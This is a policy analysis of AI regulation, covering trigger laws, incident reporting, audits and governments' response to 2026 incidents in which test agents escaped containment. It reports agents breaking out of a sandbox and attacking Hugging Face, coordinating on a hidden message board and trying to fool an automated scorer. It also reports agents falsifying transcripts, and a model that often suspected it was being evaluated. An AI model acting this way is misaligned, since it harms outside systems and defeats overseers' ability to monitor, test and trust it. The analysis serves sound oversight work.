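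Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend "no regret" policies that would help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and better defences for hospitals and power grids. In cybersecurity, defenders relied on better software and rewards for finding flaws, and did not need to restrict access to computers. The economist Joshua Gans offers some theoretical support for waiting, finding that liability after harm occurs works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

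This is a strong case against broad restrictions on AI that criminals might misuse, because hospitals can patch their systems and recover from an attack. The case is weaker for loss of control, since a society can learn from a disaster only if it survives. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition, but they acknowledge part of this problem when they say that these could make a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) harder to control.

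A government also can't avoid the choice by refusing to name a probability. If it declines to spend $1 to prevent a $1,000 harm, and expects no warning before the harm occurs, it is acting as if the chance of harm were below 0.1%. It needs good reasons to believe the chance is that low, and it may have them.

The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence for each side. The agents misbehaved during testing, before anyone had trusted them with important work, which is roughly when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect problems to appear. But the agents attacked another company, and OpenAI apparently found out only days later.

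### Would governments act on a warning?

A warning helps only if somebody responds to it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that governments will. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have AI under control and people in the industry who think regulation will solve the problem. By their account, Google's chief executive called the underlying risk of human extinction fairly high but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely people are to rally against it. As of August 2025, they saw nothing close to a serious government response.

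In the worked example, their argument implies a lower *q*, the chance that a warning comes and the government acts on it in time. If a warning is 95% likely and a timely response to it is 80% likely, *q* is 76%. At a 1% risk, acting early is then better, even though a warning is very likely.

Their evidence is mostly conversations and public remarks, and it predates the break-ins of 2026, after which governments became more active. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who disagree with them about nearly everything else, are also pessimistic about the US government. They think resilience has received so little attention because it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate. If both pairs are right, the government will most likely neither restrict AI nor prepare for accidents.

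A government too slow to act on a clear warning will probably be even slower to act without one, which is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares. This is a reason to decide on the response in advance, while there is time to argue about it, and write it into law.

### Precaution or a trigger

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't specify how much governments should do. Stricter versions place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. According to Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, governments applying such a version to AI would restrict the development of frontier models until developers could adequately prove that the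 models were safe.

A strict precautionary rule works even if no warning ever comes. But it burdens society whether or not the danger is real, and developers may be unable to meet the standard. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. For now, a law that required such assurances would amount to a ban.

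A government can instead pass a law now that takes effect when a model shows a stated capability. Several companies have made promises of this kind, known as "if-then" commitments. Suppose a testing programme costs 0.1 and raises the chance of a timely response from 50% to 80%. At a 0.2% risk, acting now costs 1, waiting without the programme costs about 1, and the trigger law costs about 0.5. At a 1% risk, the trigger law costs about 2.1, compared with 5 for waiting and 1 for acting now. A trigger law is therefore most attractive to people who think the danger is real but unlikely. Someone who thinks the danger is likely should accept such a law only if the tests would almost never miss the capability.

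How well a regulatory trigger works depends on what it measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Training compute is easy to measure, which is why the European Union and the Biden administration both used it. But *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold creates a duty for inference (running a trained model), which can also add to a model's capabilities. The paper recommends using training compute only as a first screen to pick out models for closer examination.

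The companies' own capability triggers are closer to what matters but hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. One of OpenAI's triggers for cyberattacks depended on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much extra harm would result. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's trigger without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its unfinished category for cyberattacks in February 2026. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has met a trigger.

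Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared method of measurement. For cyberattacks, they estimate the expected yearly harm with and without AI by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. If AI raised the success rate of 1,000 yearly attempts from 2% to 3%, and each success did $10 million of damage, it would add $100 million of expected harm a year. They found too little evidence to set such a figure for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they would watch for a model that breaks the previous trend in progress. They propose no separate trigger for loss of control, and their formula would be hard to apply to it because there is no record of past attempts to count.

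A workable trigger for government action on loss of control would probably have to rely on simple observations, such as whether a model can copy itself to outside machines or disable its own monitoring in a test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests also using patterns of reported incidents and new high-stakes uses, which could reveal a danger that the tests missed. It also considers a limit on total inference compute, which would be harder to evade but might not correspond to risk.

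The trigger also has to be well below the dangerous level. If a measured capability doubles every four months and officials test it every six, it can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the trigger should be at about a third of the dangerous level. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that developers in government-led projects should have to report a capability well before the risk becomes unacceptable. A low trigger will cause more false alarms, so it should first lead only to a mild response, such as an inspection or tighter security, with suspension reserved for a higher level.

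The law also has to state who decides whether a model has met the trigger and what happens if the answer is unclear. This can easily happen, as it did in November 2026 when Anthropic was uncertain about its own threshold for AI-assisted research. If an unclear result counts as a pass, a developer gains from weak tests, and a model that deliberately underperforms on them will pass. Counting it as a failure gives the developer a reason to find better tests, but regulators then need a quick way to lift the restriction when those tests show that a model is safe. Otherwise, the trigger will become a ban.

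Someone in government has to be able to run the tests. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation for now while building the institutions a government would need to regulate far more advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government. In the worked example, spending 0.1 to raise *q* from 50% to 80% is worthwhile even when the harm has only a 0.1% chance of being real, because it cuts the average cost of waiting from 0.5 to 0.3. Recruiting experts and getting access to companies' models take time, so a government would have to start well before any trigger was met.

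## How quickly did governments respond to the AI break-ins of 2026?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. Advocates of waiting to regulate AI rely on governments getting this kind of warning. The months after the disclosures are the best evidence so far of how long governments take to respond.

### What happened at Hugging Face

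OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment without direct internet access. The agents still got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them pass the test. They downloaded four private code repositories. The prototype did most of this.

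OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of an error in the test, many had been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway.

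Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The falsifications were small, but an official investigating such an incident would have to rely on the same kind of records.

The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the work to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit to worrying that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their drafting decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not depend on an invitation. According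 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, see complete transcripts and run the models themselves.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Counting from 21 July leaves out the time OpenAI took to understand what was happening. OpenAI's technical report gives the earlier dates. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to the security test and decided the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut the service down. Testing resumed two days later with new restrictions.

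The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, after contacting the company.

The alarm of 27 June came 24 days before the public disclosure on 21 July, when the attack had already been over for eight days. A government that first heard of the attack that day could not have stopped it, whatever powers it had. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

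### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models had entered outside systems during tests. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Anthropic and Meta had given agents internet access by mistake. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. OpenAI also said its models had broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia.

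Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was among the organisations that had announced serious containment failures by late August, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

These incidents make it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as one company's bad luck. Because governments received a series of warnings over two months, it is also difficult to tell which warning prompted any particular response.

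### The American response

Some of the steps taken in the United States changed what a company must do, and others only announced an intention.

| Days after disclosure | Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 July | Two House members propose an AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal |
| 34–36 | 24–26 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Order under existing law |
| 50 | 9 September | California enacts laws on AI evaluators and auditors | New state law |
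| 58 | 17 September | Eleven AI bills are out of committee, none on the House floor | Proposals |
| 70 | 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment |
| 75 | 4 October | President Trump announces a task force | Announcement |
| 118 | 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit under existing law |
| 135 | 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the accord | Voluntary commitment |
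| 163 | 31 December | Companies are due to have outside auditors | Voluntary commitment |

Congress produced the fastest proposal but then stalled. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that a Democrat and a Republican wanted homeland security officials to be able to order dangerous models shut down. Eight weeks later, the House had not voted on that bill or on any of the eleven described by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House then left early and was not due back until after the November elections, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. That week, it did pass a bill about AI's effect on electricity costs. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

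Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* describes a panel discussion in which incident reporting emerged as the subject most likely to produce early agreement. But even a bill that most legislators might support needs time on the legislative calendar, which was short in an election year.

An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary White House process for reviewing advanced models, but its details were secret. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish them, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" that month. On 19 September he promised a new "AI Force" and pledged that the administration would not hinder the industry's growth.

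Ten days later, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The vice president said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

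The accord had no legal force, although the White House was considering whether to give it some, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The task force followed on 4 October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). Deadlines came only in December 2026, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Companies are therefore supposed to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

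The accord sets no penalty for a company that has no auditor on 1 January. But a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be misleading its customers, which is one of the things California accuses OpenAI of. A court might therefore hold the company liable, though only after it had broken its promise.

State governments acted under binding law, mostly laws they already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported Alabama's subpoena and requests from other states that OpenAI preserve its documents. In September Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. These officials did not have to wait for the victim to sue. This mattered because Hugging Face's chief executive had said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When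 Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

Legislators introduced California's two new statutes, SB 813 and AB 1405, in 2025, before the break-ins. The statutes create systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The break-ins may have made the governor readier to sign them, but fifty days understates how long it takes to write such a law, because most of the work was already done.

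Some companies responded sooner than any legislature. Anthropic paused training in late July, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, four days before the accord. These pauses affected what the companies were building, but the companies could end them at any time.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union had an advantage in July because its AI Act already contained a duty to report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that this duty is limited in important ways, and argues that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose. It cites two more cases that came to light later, including a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Act lets European regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts,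 so any report that is filed could also help American officials.

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single independent body, created by statute, to oversee AI. This was only a recommendation, and the committee was responding to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, so it is weak evidence of how Britain reacted to the break-ins.

China's part in the response was mainly diplomatic. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel could be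 useful in an emergency, but only if the government using it knows about the incident.

Some diplomacy that summer favored light-touch regulation of AI. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing dated 8 September from the law firm Faegre Drinker, reported that the United States had secured an agreement on this approach among the G20, a group of major economies.

### Did the warning work?

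The Hugging Face attack did limited damage but prompted a good deal of change. Within ten weeks, two leading developers had paused training, OpenAI had shelved a model, state attorneys general were demanding documents, and the president, who had just called the danger a hoax, was hosting a ceremony about safety audits. People who expect society to learn from small AI failures before large ones arrive could reasonably see this as the start of that learning.

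Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was less reassured. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, a slow response wasted much of its value. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promised measures may also be too narrow. Researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a company followed its containment procedures and still miss a problem in how it trained the agents.

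In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that the alarm over the breach is misdirected. She thinks the real lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators "toward the wrong fixes", not that AI went rogue.

OpenAI's documents partly support this. When it disclosed the failure, the company also advertised its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other organisations' security teams to apply for access. The documents also describe familiar management failures. Staff saw an alarm and let the test continue, and leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. Rules on isolating tests, monitoring them and stopping them after an alarm would address these failures directly, whereas a federal power to shut down a model would not.

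The attack was new in that hundreds of agents organised it without anyone ordering it. The evidence comes from investigators who took no payment from OpenAI, although they did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. Poor security explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why so many of them joined in. A regulator would need to ask about both, and the second question is much harder to turn into a rule. Legal scholars were still debating the right response in November, when Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the attack reveals about the role of government. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) gives an account of the discussion.

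### If the next failure is faster or larger

The agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about three days. When a failure happens that fast, a government can respond only with the powers and people it already has.

The US government had moved quickly a few weeks earlier. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its newest models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It lifted them around 1 July. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that officials did this through letters to one company, with no stated criteria for bringing the controls back and no standard for the rest of the industry. The episode suggests that Washington can act quickly, but officials used the power against a product on the market. Export controls probably would not have reached a prototype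 that OpenAI was testing on its own machines.

A slower danger would leave more time, though perhaps not enough. Suppose officials learned today that AI agents would be able to seize control of the internet in six months, the short end of the range Amodei gave in September. If the response took as long as it did in 2026, companies would have hired voluntary auditors about 19 days before the six months ended. In those 19 days, the auditors would have to inspect the systems and somebody would have to act on their findings.

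Governments might act faster after a larger disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act, and the president signed it, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Hugging Face breach affected code repositories and killed nobody. The House went home early, but it might have stayed in session if the breach had affected hospitals. However, laws written in alarm can be bad, and they come too late to prevent the harm that prompted them.

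The 70 days are also not a reliable measure of how long Washington needs to react to an AI incident. In September there were further disclosures, Amodei called for a slowdown, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Any of these may have done more than the July attack to bring about the accord. Without them, the accord might have come later or not at all, and Congress might have moved sooner in a year without an election.

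We therefore cannot estimate the chance of a timely response from this one case, although that chance strongly affected the result of the worked example about acting early. The estimate even depends on what counts as a response. If a voluntary promise is enough, the federal government responded in ten weeks, but anyone who thinks loss of control calls for binding federal limits would say that Congress had not responded at all by then.

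## What do reporting and audit laws let a government see?

OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in late May 2026, but the public did not hear of the Hugging Face break-in until 21 July. Reporting laws are meant to shorten such delays by requiring companies to tell officials what they know.

An official can act on a fact only if five conditions are met. The law must cover the company and the model, and it must require the company to disclose the fact. The deadline must be early enough for the information to be useful. Someone independent should be able to check what the company says, and whoever receives the information needs the power to act on it. Failing one condition can make the others useless. For example, a 72-hour deadline achieves nothing if the law doesn't cover the model.

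### Five laws compared

California acted first in the United States. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis called the law a "very light-touch approach". The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

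New York and Illinois copied much of this. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share one regulatory template.

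The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing such risk. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code names loss of control as a systemic risk.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal duties and override the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

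| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or by designation | 10²⁶ |
| Is loss of control reportable? | If it kills or injures | If it kills or injures | If it kills or injures | If it leads to a "serious incident" | Yes |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours |
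| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest |
| Who receives reports | Emergency services office | Financial services department | Emergency agency and attorney general | European Commission | Commerce Department |

The state offices can pass reports to other agencies, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. In New York and Illinois, these are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first penalty is at most 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue. None of the state laws lets officials order a developer to stop running a model. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders and penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

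### When OpenAI would have had to report

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the state laws would not have treated it as a reportable loss of control, but it might have been reportable as deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception. The agents used a hidden message board and falsified some transcripts during a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI could have argued that their behavior did not show a catastrophic risk, and a regulator could have disagreed.

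Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt. On 5 July OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. If that had counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's default of 15 days. California's deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

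But the bill does not define loss of control. The events of 5 July would not qualify under the strict definition from Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI could still shut the service down. Under a loose definition, OpenAI might have to file a separate report for each of the more than 80 times it said it had lost control of its agents, and officials could miss the important ones.

The usefulness of a short deadline also depends on when the clock starts. In New York, Illinois and the federal bill, it starts when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This is better than starting the clock only when the developer concludes that one has occurred. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff let the test continue. A regulator could argue that staff already had the necessary facts, however they interpreted them.

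### What the laws require for internal use

All four American texts cover internal use to some extent. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's requirement matches California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In New York and Illinois, the safety framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight.

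The developer writes the summaries, which go to officials confidentially. They are three months apart, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the first signs of trouble and the public disclosure, so the whole episode could have happened between two summaries.

Developers must produce the more detailed report on each model only when they deploy it, which means making it available to a third party. The statutes exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI would therefore not have had to produce this report for the research prototype that did most of the hacking, since the company never meant to release it.

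The EU AI Act is weaker on this point because it mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. A model used only internally generally doesn't count as placed on the market unless its use is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must start assessing its risks during development, but one that keeps its best model for its own research might have no obligations under the Act.

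### Many leading models fall below the threshold

A threshold of 10²⁶ misses most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. backslashN quotes Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as writing that many had used "considerably less". The laws count later training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the original run, but Anthropic's figures reportedly include it already, so these models would still fall below the threshold.

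Nesov names Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as possible exceptions and guesses that several versions of its Opus model fell below the threshold. If so, the American laws cover Anthropic's strongest models but not others that it sells as leading products.

Revenue tests do not close this gap. The state laws define a "large frontier developer" as a company that has both trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies' frameworks, model reports and incident reports have to cover only the models above the compute threshold. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

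The FRONTIER Act replaces the revenue test with two tiers based on revenue and spending over three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The examples below show how the rules would apply to four invented models.

| Model | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
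|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, from a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue and $30 billion in AI spending | All duties | All duties | Covered |
| 5 × 10²⁵, from the same company | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶, from a start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending | Basic model reports and incident reports | Framework and yearly audit too | Covered |
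| 2 × 10²⁶, from a company with no revenue and $5 billion in AI spending, for internal use only | Incident reports only | Incident reports only | Probably not covered |

The spending test helps with the start-up, which might be doing dangerous work long before it earns much, but not with the efficient model in the second row. Strangely, the company in the last row, which sells nothing and uses all its AI for its own research, would not have to report on internal use.

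The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, it will have fallen about ninefold between the signing of SB 53 and the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. A developer could then use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the European threshold, to match a model that took just over 10²⁶ in September 2025. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warned that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

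The federal bill would make this harder to fix, because the official in charge could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Yet the bill requires that official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish works for a competitor of OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because developers usually keep their training figures secret. This secrecy is also a problem for enforcement, since a regulator needs to know a model's training compute to tell whether the law applies.

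Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks objected on 30 November that this could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that some leading models had used less than a tenth of his estimate.

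The worry about small companies is reasonable, and financial tests could help address it. A law could set a low compute threshold but apply the expensive duties only to companies that spend billions on AI. It could also cover every general-purpose model such a company trains. Officials would then not have to argue about operation counts, but large companies would have to do some paperwork for plainly harmless models.

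### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers to address catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

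Much of the dispute began over a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". Some conservatives opposed it too. Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors argue that one set of rules is easier to follow than many, and Obernolte's office describes the July bill as "a single, clear national standard".

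On paper, the federal bill would give a government more information than any of the state laws it would replace, because it has the broadest duty to report a loss of control and the strongest outside checks. Carson's objection is still reasonable because of the 10²⁶ threshold. If that proved too high, neither California, for its own developers, nor the federal regulator could lower it. Only Congress could, and it passed none of its AI safety bills in the months after the break-in.

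New York has a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. Its regulator can accept a report made under federal rules, but only if those rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### What an audit can establish

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether a company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. New York removed audits from its law in the final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The auditors promised in the White House Accord are due by 31 December 2026, but no statute sets out what they may see.

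An audit of this kind mostly checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass while one with an ambitious framework fails. The engrossed Illinois bill, which predates the signed Act, gives auditors the materials they reasonably need but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. The state receives a copy of the audit report with the developer's redactions.

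The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring each very large developer to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, including those for internal use. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this design because the law would not have to set technical standards that soon go out of date.

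The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which might be lenient to keep the contract. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result. It also requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to protect themselves by listing every conceivable one.

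The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is harder to defend. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. On a plain reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $100 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were $150 billion. Many people would not want a private firm to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe because the expected benefits were larger.

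Even an auditor with full access and a good standard has to rely partly on tests of the model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the suspicion made the model behave better, but if it did, the test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

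Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test scenarios and the model suspects a test in 96% of them, leaving 40 in which it does not. Suppose also that the model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and in 1% of those cases. The chance that the auditor sees no misbehaviour is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need about 300 runs in which the model suspects nothing, which would take roughly 7,500 scenarios. If the model suspected a test in only 5% of its real work, it would misbehave about 9,500 times in a million tasks.

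The calculation depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary use. If it did so almost as often as it does in audits, its good behaviour might carry over, and the 96% would be less worrying. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, and then the auditor cannot tell which runs to trust.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability. An audit that uses little computing power could therefore miss an ability that a criminal, or the developer itself, would discover by using more. Hard tests are also running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by arguing that a model's abilities stay below some level. A test that the model passes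 easily cannot support that argument.

### Whistleblowers, resident inspectors and logs

One response is to rely less on tests and more on people who see the model at work. Employees at OpenAI reportedly warned executives about weak oversight of testing before the break-in became public. California and Illinois protect staff who report such dangers to the authorities, while New York dropped this protection along with audits. The Illinois bill also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share reports with directors every quarter.

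These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something odd in a model's output would have to rely on general whistleblower law. A government also can't predict whether a whistleblower will come forward in time, or at all.

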